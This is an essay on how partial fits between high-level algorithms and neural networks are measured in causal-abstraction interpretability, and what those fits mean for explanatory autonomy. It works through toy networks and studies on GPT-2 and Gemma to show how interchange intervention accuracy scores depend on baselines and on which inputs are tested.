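# When a High-Level Model Only Partly Fits a Neural Network: What Follows for Explanatory Autonomy

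## High-level explanations of neural networks and the idea of autonomy

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Anyone who has a network's files can read every weight, record every activation (the number a neuron takes on for a given input), and compute exactly what the network will do. But people can't understand how the network solves its task by reading millions or billions of numbers. So researchers propose a short algorithm that people can follow, and test whether the network works the same way. They do this by changing an internal state of the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

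A high-level algorithm usually predicts the results of only some interventions on a neural network. If it predicts 70% of them correctly, it might explain most of the network, be a useful simplification, or simply be wrong, since a correct algorithm would not fail on the other 30%. Which of these is right bears on an old dispute in the philosophy of science over whether a high-level explanation, such as one in psychology or economics, can be adequate without the lower-level details. Defining a perfect match exactly helps clarify what a partial match means.

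### Two pairs of objects

A standard small example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true", while (A, B, C, C) is "false". Psychologists have used versions of the task since the 1980s to test whether children and animals can reason about relations between relations. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether those two answers agree.

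To compare this algorithm with a network, we need to describe both in the same format, usually as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. The algorithm becomes a model with seven variables: four for the objects, B₁ and B₂ for whether the first and second pairs match, and C for the final answer. The network becomes a model with one variable per neuron, and its weights supply the mechanisms. The network is the low-level model and the algorithm is the high-level model. An intervention on either model replaces a variable's mechanism with a chosen value, and everything downstream runs as usual. For example, setting B₁ to "same" makes C come out as though the first pair matched, even if it doesn't.

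Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network for this task that is small enough to check by hand, a cut-down version of one that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, had built. Let each object be 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four neurons. Two of them compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with zero in place of any negative result, and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. If the first pair match, the first two neurons both read 0; if the pair differ, one reads 1 and the other 0. The sum of those two readings is therefore the size of the difference in the first pair, d₁, and the other two neurons give d₂ in the same way. A second hidden layer and an output neuron then compute

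$$y = \max(0,\; |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2))$$

The network outputs "true" when y is 0 and "false" when y is above 0. With one differing pair, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the output is "false". With two, the sum is 0 − 1.98 = −1.98, which becomes 0, so the output is "true".

An alignment between the two models assigns each high-level variable a group of neurons and a rule for reading the variable's value from them. Here the first two hidden neurons carry B₁, which is "same" if their readings are equal and "different" otherwise. The next two carry B₂, and the output neuron carries C. The alignment assigns no variable to the second hidden layer.

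Once researchers have an alignment, they can run interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input, the base, while setting some internal part to the value it takes on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match and the answer is "true", and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. The intervention copies the values of the first two neurons, 1 and 0, from the source run into the base run. Now d₁ is 1 and d₂ is still 0, so y is 0.01 and the answer changes to "false". The same swap in the algorithm takes B₁ = "different" from the source and keeps B₂ = "same" from the base. This also yields "false", so the two models agree on this intervention.

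### Exact abstraction

Causal abstraction, in its exact form, is the relation that holds when such agreement never fails. With L for the network and H for the algorithm, the condition is

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here L with the subscript i stands for the state of the network once it has run under that intervention. The function τ translates states of the network into values of the high-level variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Read aloud: intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, and the outcome is the same as if one had translated the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

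When τ and ω come from an alignment like the one above, with a separate group of neurons for each high-level variable, the relation is called constructive abstraction. It consists of ignoring some neurons, grouping others, and treating different activation patterns within a group as the same value.

This condition is demanding because a single failed intervention breaks it. The larger hand-built network has three possible shapes as objects, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 pairings of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources (one for each intermediate variable). Geiger and colleagues supply code that verifies the equation for all of these.

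The condition is also limited because the alignment translates only activations that some permitted input produces, so even an exact abstraction guarantees nothing about other activations. For example, if the small network receives arbitrary numbers instead of 0s and 1s, it wrongly outputs "false" when the numbers within each pair differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

### Variables spread over many neurons

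Hand-built networks keep their variables in tidy groups of neurons, and trained networks mostly don't. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, and it tends to produce overlapping codes in which one neuron contributes to several variables at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can hide a perfectly good algorithm. Their illustration is a network for logical AND with two hidden neurons. The neurons hold the two inputs, p and q, after a rotation by 20 degrees:

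$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. We align p with the first neuron and q with the second, run the network on the base input (0, 1), and set h₁ to the value it has on the source input (1, 1). The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". But the algorithm outputs "true" when p is switched to true, because q is already true. The network therefore does not seem to implement the algorithm.

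If we instead rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, the coordinates are p and q again. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward gives a sum of 1.88. Both models then output "true", and their outputs also match on every other swap. The network already implemented the algorithm, but along axes that did not line up with single neurons.

With two neurons one can spot the right rotation by eye. In a layer with hundreds of them, someone has to search for it, and the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced for this is distributed alignment search:

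1. Choose a layer of the network, and decide how many dimensions each high-level variable gets.
2. Start from some rotation of the layer's activations and assign a block of the rotated coordinates (a subspace) to each variable.
3. Run the network on a base and on one or more sources. Rotate the activations, overwrite a block in the base run with the same block from a source run, rotate back, and let the rest of the network finish.
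4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives under the same swap.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so as to shrink the disagreement, and repeat. The network and the algorithm stay frozen throughout, and only the alignment changes.

They tested this on a three-layer network that they had trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Guessing would score about 0.50. In the first layer, the best rotation scored 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of unrotated neurons reached at most 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one scored 0.73.

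The 1.00 calls for some caution because it is the best of three runs and was measured on the same interventions used to fit the rotation. With the smallest subspace tested in a network of that size, the score was 0.88. In the second layer, no setting scored above 0.67, though that may only mean that the network has already merged the two comparisons into one by then. Still, the scores of 0.73 and 1.00 came from the same network and the same algorithm, so a figure like 70% always describes a network, an algorithm and an alignment together.

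### Three claims that share a name

The idea of autonomy comes largely from arguments about psychology. Crane's *The Autonomy of Psychology* describes the picture behind it as a "layered world". Mental properties depend on physical ones, but many different physical arrangements can realize the same mental property, so psychological explanation can be scientific without being reduced to physics. Algorithms relate to networks in a similar way, since many networks with different weights could run the three-step equality algorithm.

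Explanatory autonomy is the claim that a high-level explanation can be good without citing the lower-level details that realize it. For the equality network, this would mean that "it answered false because the first pair matched and the second didn't" can be a good explanation without mentioning weights. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, claims only that the high-level explanation is no worse than a low-level one would be if someone could produce it. One of his examples is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. Once we know that the target is red, its exact shade adds nothing to the explanation of the pecking.

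People also use "autonomy" for the claim that researchers can find and confirm high-level explanations without studying the lower level. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* defends explanatory autonomy but rejects the related idea that psychology has its own privileged methods and sources of evidence. Its reason is that what confirms a model is different from what makes it explanatory. In neural networks, for example, every interchange intervention manipulates activations, so researchers can't run these tests from the high level alone, but an algorithm that passes them need not mention neurons.

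Causal autonomy is the claim that the high level has causes of its own. Menzies and List (2010) discuss it in *The causal autonomy of the special sciences*. As Woodward reports their view, some high-level causal relations survive changes in the low-level details that realize them, and in those cases the high-level causal claim excludes the low-level one. For the equality network, this would mean that the match in the first pair caused the answer and the particular activations did not. Woodward accepts that such relations are insensitive to low-level detail but does not accept the exclusion, so one can believe in explanatory autonomy and still grant that the neurons are causes.

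Writers use these labels differently. Crane, for instance, reserves "explanatory autonomy" for the idea that psychology has a method of explanation that the other sciences lack. Partial fit most directly threatens the claim that an explanation can be good without low-level detail. Whether that claim is true does not depend on one's views about discovery or about which level does the causing.

### What an exact fit would settle

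If a network stood in the exact relation to an algorithm, the case for autonomy would be easy to make. In the small hand-built network, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce different readings in the first two hidden neurons, but both readings translate to "different". Since the equation holds for every swap, replacing one reading with the other never changes the answer. Once the value of B₁ is fixed, the remaining facts about those two neurons make no difference to the answer. Woodward calls this condition conditional irrelevance and bases autonomy on it. So an explanation that cites B₁ and omits the neurons leaves out nothing that matters to the answer, at least for the inputs and interventions that the abstraction covers.

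This exact relation between a high-level model and a trained network "rarely obtains in practice", Geiger and colleagues write in the paper on distributed alignment search, and they think it unlikely for networks that have learned complex real-world tasks. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs on ordinary inputs, so it does not train a network to behave like any particular algorithm when researchers transplant part of one computation into another. Philosophers who defended autonomy for psychology did not count on a perfect fit either. Jerry Fodor, the best known of them, expected the laws of the higher-level sciences to have exceptions.

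Geiger and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that follows the three-step equality algorithm except on one pair of unequal objects, which it treats as equal. On a strict reading of the theory, this network does not implement the three-step algorithm but a more complicated one that includes the exception and fits perfectly. Yet it is natural to say that the network runs the simple algorithm and gets this input wrong, and we can call the result an internal mistake only if we treat the simple algorithm as the one the network is running. Geiger and colleagues note that whether an approximation can ever explain better than a more accurate causal account is a familiar question in the philosophy of science.

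## How partial fit is measured

A network that follows the equality algorithm on everything except one pair of objects fails the exact test, and so does a network that doesn't follow the algorithm at all. To tell the two apart, researchers need a test that measures the degree of fit instead of returning a yes or no.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build one by adding three things to the exact condition:

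- a function Sim, which compares two states of the high-level model and returns a number;
- a probability distribution ℙ over interventions, which sets how much each intervention counts;
- a statistic 𝕊, such as the mean or the maximum, which reduces all those numbers to one.

The degree of fit is then

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}),\; \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\,\big]$$

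The two terms inside Sim are the two sides of the exact equation. The graded version measures how close they are rather than requiring them to be equal, and the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction if the result passes some cutoff. Researchers choose the cutoff and the other three ingredients.

In one of their examples, a low-level model adds any two whole numbers and a high-level model adds only multiples of ten. Suppose the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, the low-level result of 37 is rounded to 30, and the high-level model also gets 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the low-level result of 42 is rounded to 40, but the high-level model still gets 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, and 0 otherwise. The mean error is therefore 4.5, although no single addition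 has that error.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one choice of the three ingredients. Sim is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 if they don't, the interventions are interchange interventions, and the statistic is the mean. For a single high-level variable and N possible inputs, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}(b,s) = \mathcal{H}(b,s)\big]$$

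Here L(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, H(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and the bold 1 equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Running all N² pairs is impractical when there are many inputs, so researchers usually test a random sample, which supports at most a statistical guarantee about the rest.

Ordinary accuracy is the special case of interchange intervention accuracy that uses only pairs in which the base and the source are the same input. In these pairs, the swap replaces an activation with itself, so the network and the algorithm both give their normal answers.

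### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check in full. It is another network for logical AND, with inputs p and q (1 for true, 0 for false) and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q$$

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true, and 0.55 or less otherwise, so the network gets all four inputs right. The algorithm has one variable for p and one for q, and the alignment assigns the first neuron to p and the second to q. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of a base and a source, and swapping one of the two variables at a time gives 32 interchange interventions.

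In one example, the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we swap the first neuron. The algorithm takes p = 1 from the source and keeps q = 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The network takes h₁ = 0.45 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.5 from the base. These sum to 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

The two small weights cause the problem. The first neuron mostly carries p but also gets 0.05 from q, and the second gets 0.05 from p. When both inputs are true, these extras raise the sum from 0.95 to 1.05. In the swap, each neuron's value comes from a run in which the other input was false, so both extras are missing, leaving the sum at 0.95. No ordinary input puts the network in this state, so tests on ordinary inputs could not have revealed the problem.

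The mirror-image swap of the second neuron also gives 0.95. Four more swaps lose one extra each and give exactly 1. The network outputs "true" only above 1, so it outputs "false" on these four where the algorithm outputs "true". In total there are six failures out of 32, for an IIA of 81.25%. If the network output "true" at exactly 1, its answers to all four inputs would stay the same, but its IIA would be 93.75%.

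### Averages and worst cases

IIA is a mean, so it can hide rare large errors. Suppose two networks each output a probability that the answer is "true", and we run 100 swaps on both. The first network's probability is off by 0.02 on every swap. The second network's is exactly right on 98 swaps, but on the other two it assigns "true" a probability of 1 when the algorithm outputs "false". Both networks have a mean error of 0.02, but the second's largest error is 1.

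Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, build their definition on the largest error. Leaving out the part that deals with background conditions, it is

$$d(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{H}) = \max_{i}\; \mathrm{dist}\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}),\; \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

The algorithm is an approximate abstraction within α if this maximum is at most α, and an α of 0 gives the exact relation. Anyone who knows α can trust every prediction to within α, which an average does not guarantee. However, the maximum is useful only with graded outputs. If two outputs can only agree or disagree, a single failed swap raises the maximum to 1, so the measure reduces to the exact test.

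Measuring error as a maximum also makes it possible to reason in steps. If an algorithm fits a network exactly, and a simpler algorithm never differs from the first by more than α, then the simpler algorithm is within α of the network. But if an algorithm fits one network exactly, and a second network stays within α of the first, the algorithm's error on the second network can exceed α, because the translation may turn a small difference in activations into a large difference in a high-level variable. Beckers and colleagues bound this error by kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation magnifies a difference between the two networks.

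Some algorithms that fit roughly can't be repaired into ones that fit exactly, even when the alignment simply sorts low-level variables into groups. For example, suppose X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. An alignment could group X₁ and X₃ into a high-level variable Y₁ and treat X₂ as Y₂. Setting X₁ and X₃ determines X₂, so Y₁ affects Y₂. But setting X₂ changes X₃, so Y₂ also affects Y₁. An algorithm whose steps run in a fixed order can't include both effects, so no change to its rules will make it exact as long as it keeps these two variables. A partial fit can therefore mean that an algorithm has the right variables but slightly wrong rules, or that it has the wrong variables, and we can't tell which from the size of the error.

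For alignments of this kind, they prove that one can always do the reverse and change the low-level mechanisms until the algorithm fits exactly. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the changed network will resemble the real one.

For some purposes, Beckers and colleagues replace the maximum error with other measures. Some weight each low-level way of carrying out an intervention by how likely it is, and others give the probability of an error above a chosen size. Their example is setting a room to 70°F. Someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest until the average came out right, and a model that represents only the average temperature would then make terrible predictions, but nobody heats a room that way. It is less clear which swaps in a neural network are too unrealistic to count much. The failed AND swap puts the network in a state that no input produces,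 but so do many interchange interventions, and they are informative partly for that reason.

Researchers who simplify a model in several stages also want to know the total error from the errors of the stages. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that this isn't possible with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their example is a model of two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. With both units at their top setting, deleting the influence of one unit from the model gives an error of 0.22, and then deleting the influence of the other gives an error of 0.39. The total error is 1.52, much more than the sum of 0.61. Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases in which two steps with arbitrarily small errors produce an arbitrarily large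 total error.

Their alternative is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how easily one could tell which of two distributions a sample came from. They define the error as its largest value over all high-level interventions, and prove that the error of two steps together is never more than the sum of their separate errors. In the air conditioner example, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and their combined error is 0.37. The same bound holds for mismatch rates if every stage uses the same swaps. If one algorithm disagrees with the network on 10% of swaps, and a simpler one disagrees with the first on 5%, the simpler one disagrees with the network on at most 15%.

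The two groups disagree about whether the researcher should choose the distance. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher because people studying the same system may care about different variables. Rischel and Weichwald object that this makes researchers decide how important the high-level variables are before they know whether those variables are any good. Their own measure avoids that decision but treats all wrong predictions alike, so predicting 69°F when the answer is 70°F can be as bad as predicting 20°F.

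### One network, many scores

An IIA score can change a great deal while the network stays the same, most obviously because the mix of test pairs changes. In the AND network, only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the answer, and the network gets 4 of them right. The other 24 should leave the answer alone, and the network gets 22 of them right. If p and q were instead aligned with neurons that do nothing, no swap would change the answer, so that alignment would get 24 of the 32 swaps right (75%), only two fewer than the real alignment.

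The problem can be much worse. In the hierarchical equality task, suppose we draw every object at random from a set of 100. A pair then matches only 1% of the time, so in about 2% of cases the first pair matches in either the base or the source but not both. A dead neuron would therefore score about 98% as the carrier of the variable for whether the first pair matches.

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, guard against this by computing two scores: sensitivity, on swaps that should change the variable, and invariance, on swaps that should leave it as it is. They then give both equal weight. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the pairs in advance, and its multiple-choice tasks include sources with different answer symbols or a different order of answers, so that the correct answer changes. Either policy is sensible, but a score from one is not comparable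 with a score from the other. The AND network shows how far the numbers can drift apart:

| Swaps counted | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base and source are the same input (ordinary accuracy) | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| All swaps | 26 of 32 | 81.25% |
| All swaps, with equal weight for those that should change the answer and those that shouldn't | 4 of 8 and 22 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Only swaps that should change the answer | 4 of 8 | 50% |
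| Only swaps after which the algorithm answers "true" | 2 of 8 | 25% |

The number of possible outputs matters too. A guess is right half the time when there are two equally common answers, but only 1% of the time when there are a hundred. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) simplified image classifiers by replacing some hidden units with constants, and treated each smaller network as a high-level model of the original. With half the units left, the IIA was 67.5% for a network that sorts images into 10 classes and 36.9% for one that sorts them into 100. If we rescale these scores so that guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1, they become 0.64 and 0.36. The AND network's 81.25% becomes 0.25 if we count the dead-neuron score of 75% as its zero, which makes it a worse result than the 36.9%.

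Guessing is often too weak a baseline, though. When Asiaee kept a random half of the units in the 10-class network, the score was still 53.8%. Choosing the units carefully raised it to 67.5%, a gain of about 14 points. Comparing 67.5% only with the 10% from guessing would greatly overstate that gain.

IIA also counts only the top answer, so a network that gives that answer a probability of 51% gets the same score as one that gives it 99%. Asiaee therefore measured KL divergence between the full outputs as well. On a standard set of handwritten digits, two ways of choosing units differed significantly in KL divergence but not in IIA. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares swaps along a learned direction with swaps of the network's whole internal state at the same place. In 317 cases, both kinds of swap got every test pair right, so accuracy could not distinguish them, but the learned-direction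 swap had a larger effect on the output than the whole-state swap.

### How small errors become mismatches

Comparing only top answers can also make a fit seem worse than it is, because a small difference in scores can change the top answer. A classifier scores every possible answer and gives the one with the highest score. The margin is that answer's lead over the runner-up. If a high-level model's scores are always within ε of the network's, the leader can lose at most ε and the runner-up can gain at most ε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2ε. The top answer can therefore change only if the network's margin was 2ε or less.

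Asiaee's margin theorem turns this into a guarantee. For every ε above 0,

$$\mathrm{IIA} \;\geq\; 1 - M(2\epsilon) - \frac{D}{\epsilon^2}$$

M(2ε) is the share of swaps on which the network's margin is 2ε or less. D is the average squared error of the high-level model's scores, summed over the possible answers. D/ε² is an upper limit on how often at least one score is off by more than ε.

Suppose D is 0.01 and we choose an ε of 0.5, so that the last term is 0.04. If the margin is always above 1, the two models must agree on at least 96% of swaps. If the margin is 1 or less on 30% of swaps, the same calculation guarantees agreement on only 66%, although the scores are just as accurate as before. This is because when the network is nearly undecided, the two models can give different answers even if their scores differ only slightly. The true IIA may well be higher, since the calculation gives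 only a lower limit.

The theorem needs a high-level model that produces scores, as Asiaee's smaller networks do. An algorithm that outputs only "true" or "false" doesn't qualify, but the AND network shows the same effect. Its six failures miss the threshold by at most 0.05. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.94 would make all 32 swaps come out right without changing the answers to the four ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues fixed the failures by training. One update on one failed swap changed the weights slightly and raised the share of correct swaps from 81.25% to 100%. Another network could also get 81.25% of swaps right but miss the threshold on the rest by so much that no small adjustment would help.

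### What a bare percentage tells a reader

In the paper with the AND network, Geiger and colleagues write that a higher IIA gives us more license to reason about the algorithm instead of the network. This is reasonable when comparing two algorithms on the same network, with the same swaps and equally flexible alignments, but not when comparing percentages from different papers. A score of 81% means only that the network and the algorithm gave the same top answer on 81% of the swaps the researchers ran, under the alignment they chose. A reader also needs to know how many of those swaps should have changed the answer, what a dead neuron or a random choice of units would have scored, and how far off the network was when the two disagreed. Even then, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that one overall figure doesn't show which inputs the failures fall on. A flexible enough alignment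 can also raise the figure by itself.

The same questions apply to a figure of 100%. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports a proposed match on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction. A perfect fit can also be worthless. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022), Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas point out that one can minimize a high-level model's error by merging all variables into one variable with one value, which leaves no error because the model predicts nothing. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023), they give an example in which a two-variable model of smoking and health has an error of about 0.385 relative to a more detailed model, while a single-variable model has an error of 0. They propose measuring the information a high-level model discards as well as its error.

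The same trade-off applies to algorithms for neural networks. An algorithm with no variables between input and output has nothing inside it to swap, so it gets a perfect score on any network that answers correctly. The three-step equality algorithm can score lower because it also specifies what happens between input and output.

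## Which inputs an abstraction fits

An algorithm with an IIA of 70% may fail on swaps scattered at random, or it may fit some inputs exactly and others not at all. In the second case, the region of inputs it fits can make up a larger share of all inputs than the IIA, because every swap involves two inputs. If swaps succeed only when the base and the source are both in the region, a region with 84% of the inputs gives an IIA of about 70% (0.84 × 0.84), and a region with half the inputs gives 25%. To find such regions, researchers run swaps between many pairs of inputs and look for groups within which swaps almost always succeed.

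### Adding three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. The network learned to get all 1,000 possible sums right. It might add X and Y first and then Z, or Y and Z first and then X, so the researchers wrote a separate algorithm for each state the network could be in partway through. Each algorithm has one variable between input and output, which holds a single number if the network hasn't added anything yet, a partial sum (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z) if it has added two of the numbers, and the total if it has finished.

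They then used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in each layer. They could find X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the scores changed gradually, and only the algorithm with the total fitted perfectly. The best partial sum was X + Y, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right, so at Y it can use X but not Z. The network as a whole didn't switch from one state to the next at any single layer.

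Pîslar and colleagues took this to mean that, within a single layer, the network is in different states for different inputs. So they built combined algorithms, which use different steps for different inputs. One of their illustrations goes by the size of X: it adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if X is larger. For 2 + 5 + 9 the intermediate value is 7, and for 5 + 2 + 9 it is 11, although the total is 16 both times. In the experiments, a search procedure decided which inputs went with which algorithm:

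1. For each algorithm, take every pair of inputs, run the swap in both directions, and record how many of the two swaps come out right.
2. Rank the inputs by how well their swaps went.
3. Go down the ranking and add inputs to a group for as long as the IIA within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
4. Give the largest group to its algorithm, set those inputs aside, and repeat with the rest.

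Any inputs left over go to the algorithm with the total. This one is trivial: it fits at every layer, but it leaves open how the network gets to the total. A combined algorithm can therefore always improve its score by sending more inputs there. To keep track of this, Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a hypothesis as well as its faithfulness, which they equate with IIA:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

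At layer 7, combined algorithms covered more inputs than single ones when the threshold was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, a single algorithm could cover as many inputs as a combined one. So how much of the network an algorithm explains depends on how many failures one accepts. The scores also count only swaps between inputs in the same group. If a combined algorithm splits the inputs into two equal groups, the scores leave out half of all possible swaps, because their base and source are in different groups.

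### Perfect groups that come for free

Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y). Each expression has two truth values, an AND or an OR between them, and three places for an optional "not", which makes 64 inputs. The network could evaluate an expression from the inside out, or it could first use De Morgan's laws to push the outer "not" inward, which turns this example into X ∨ ¬Y. At layer 10 and a threshold of 100%, no single algorithm in their comparison covered more than 50% of the inputs. An algorithm that combined X with X′ (the value of X after its own "not") covered 75%, and one that combined the "not" in front of X with the first term of the De Morgan version covered 88%.

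Dead neurons provide a baseline for these figures, as they did for overall IIA. X′ is true for 32 inputs, which is 50% of the total. Swapping X′ between any two of them should leave the answer unchanged, because both have the same value, so dead neurons would get a perfect score on this group. X is true for 16 of the other 32 inputs, and dead neurons would get a perfect score on those for the same reason. Together the two groups cover 75% of the inputs, which is the most that dead neurons can cover if each algorithm gets one group. Only the 88% figure exceeds this baseline.

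The algorithms in this experiment probably weren't aligned to dead neurons. At a threshold of 80%, each algorithm covered all 64 inputs, whereas dead neurons in place of X′ would have scored only about 75% overall. The size of a perfect group doesn't rule out dead neurons, though, because a group is informative only if it contains many swaps that should change the answer.

### Mapping where swaps succeed

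*Bucketing the Good Apples* turns the search for regions into a general procedure. It keeps one hypothesis and asks where it holds:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap can't be due to an ordinary mistake.
2. Find an alignment for the hypothesis by any standard method.
3. Draw a graph with one point per input, and connect two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
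4. Train a classifier to predict from an input alone whether it belongs to the group.

Finding the largest fully connected group in a graph is too slow in general. The search therefore starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, adds one input at a time, and keeps the largest group it finds.

The researchers first tried this on a logic task. GPT-2 small reads six symbols, t₀ to t₅, and has to evaluate three comparisons:

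$$o_1: t_2 \neq t_4 \qquad o_2: t_0 \neq t_5 \qquad o_3: t_1 = t_3$$

The correct answer is (o₁ ∧ o₂) ∨ o₃, and the network gives it 99.7% of the time. The hypothesis was that a certain place in layer 7 already holds the final answer. The best alignment there had an IIA of about 0.78.

The graph split the inputs into two groups. In the well-fitted group, o₁ ∧ o₂ was false, so the formula reduced to o₃. In the other group, o₁ ∧ o₂ was true, so the answer was always "true". Swaps mostly succeeded within each group and mostly failed between them.

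A simpler hypothesis, that the place holds o₃ and not the final answer, explains this pattern. If the place holds exactly o₃, a swap goes wrong only when o₃ is false in the source and o₁ ∧ o₂ differs between base and source. Each comparison was true half the time in the task, so the chances of these conditions are 1/2 and 3/8. They multiply to 3/16, so the overall IIA should be about 0.81, close to the reported 0.78.

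Successful swaps on the first group of inputs therefore don't show that the original hypothesis is right for those inputs. The final answer and o₃ are the same there, so the swaps can't favor the original hypothesis over the simpler one. Inputs in the other group can distinguish the two hypotheses, and the original fails on them. A proposed algorithm can fit a region perfectly because it is right only there, or because a simpler algorithm is right everywhere and agrees with it in that region. Deciding between these explanations requires working out what the proposed algorithm reduces to within the region.

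The researchers used the failure to improve the hypothesis. They added o₁ ∧ o₂ as a variable and found a near-perfect alignment for it at another position in layer 7. A position in layer 5 fitted it only partly. They sorted the inputs again and found that o₁ was false throughout the well-fitted group, so they split that variable too. They ended up with the full formula (o₁ ∧ o₂) ∨ o₃. The result is also evidence against (o₁ ∨ o₃) ∧ (o₂ ∨ o₃), which is equivalent but uses different steps.

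### Edges and middles

The procedure's second case is a memory task for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt lists ten people who each fill a container with a liquid, and then asks who filled a particular container. The positional hypothesis is that the network finds the container's place in the list and then looks up the person at that place. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were interchangeable under this hypothesis. The well-fitted group consisted mostly of questions about the first three places and the last, while the inputs outside it were mostly questions about the six places in between.

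Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found this pattern and worked out what happens in the middle. Their study compared three ways in which a network might retrieve an item:

- the positional mechanism, which stores the item's place in the list;
- the lexical mechanism, which stores the word in the question and looks for whatever goes with it;
- the reflexive mechanism, which stores a pointer to the answer itself.

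All three normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed swaps that make their answers differ. In one example, the base lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. Suppose we copy the retrieval state from the source into the base. If it holds Ann's place in the source list, the answer should be "jam", which is in second place in the base. If it holds the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which goes with Ann in the base. If it holds a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

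In a list of 20 entries, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at both ends. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the network's behavior, and many of the remaining answers were a few places away from the predicted one. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this imprecision, and which of them mattered more depended on where in its entry the answer came. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

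Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a single algorithm in which all three mechanisms contribute to the score of each entry i:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the entries that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve centered on i_P. Its width σ depends on i_P and is greatest when i_P is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to one entry. The weights w and the width σ come from fitting the formula to 70% of the measured output distributions.

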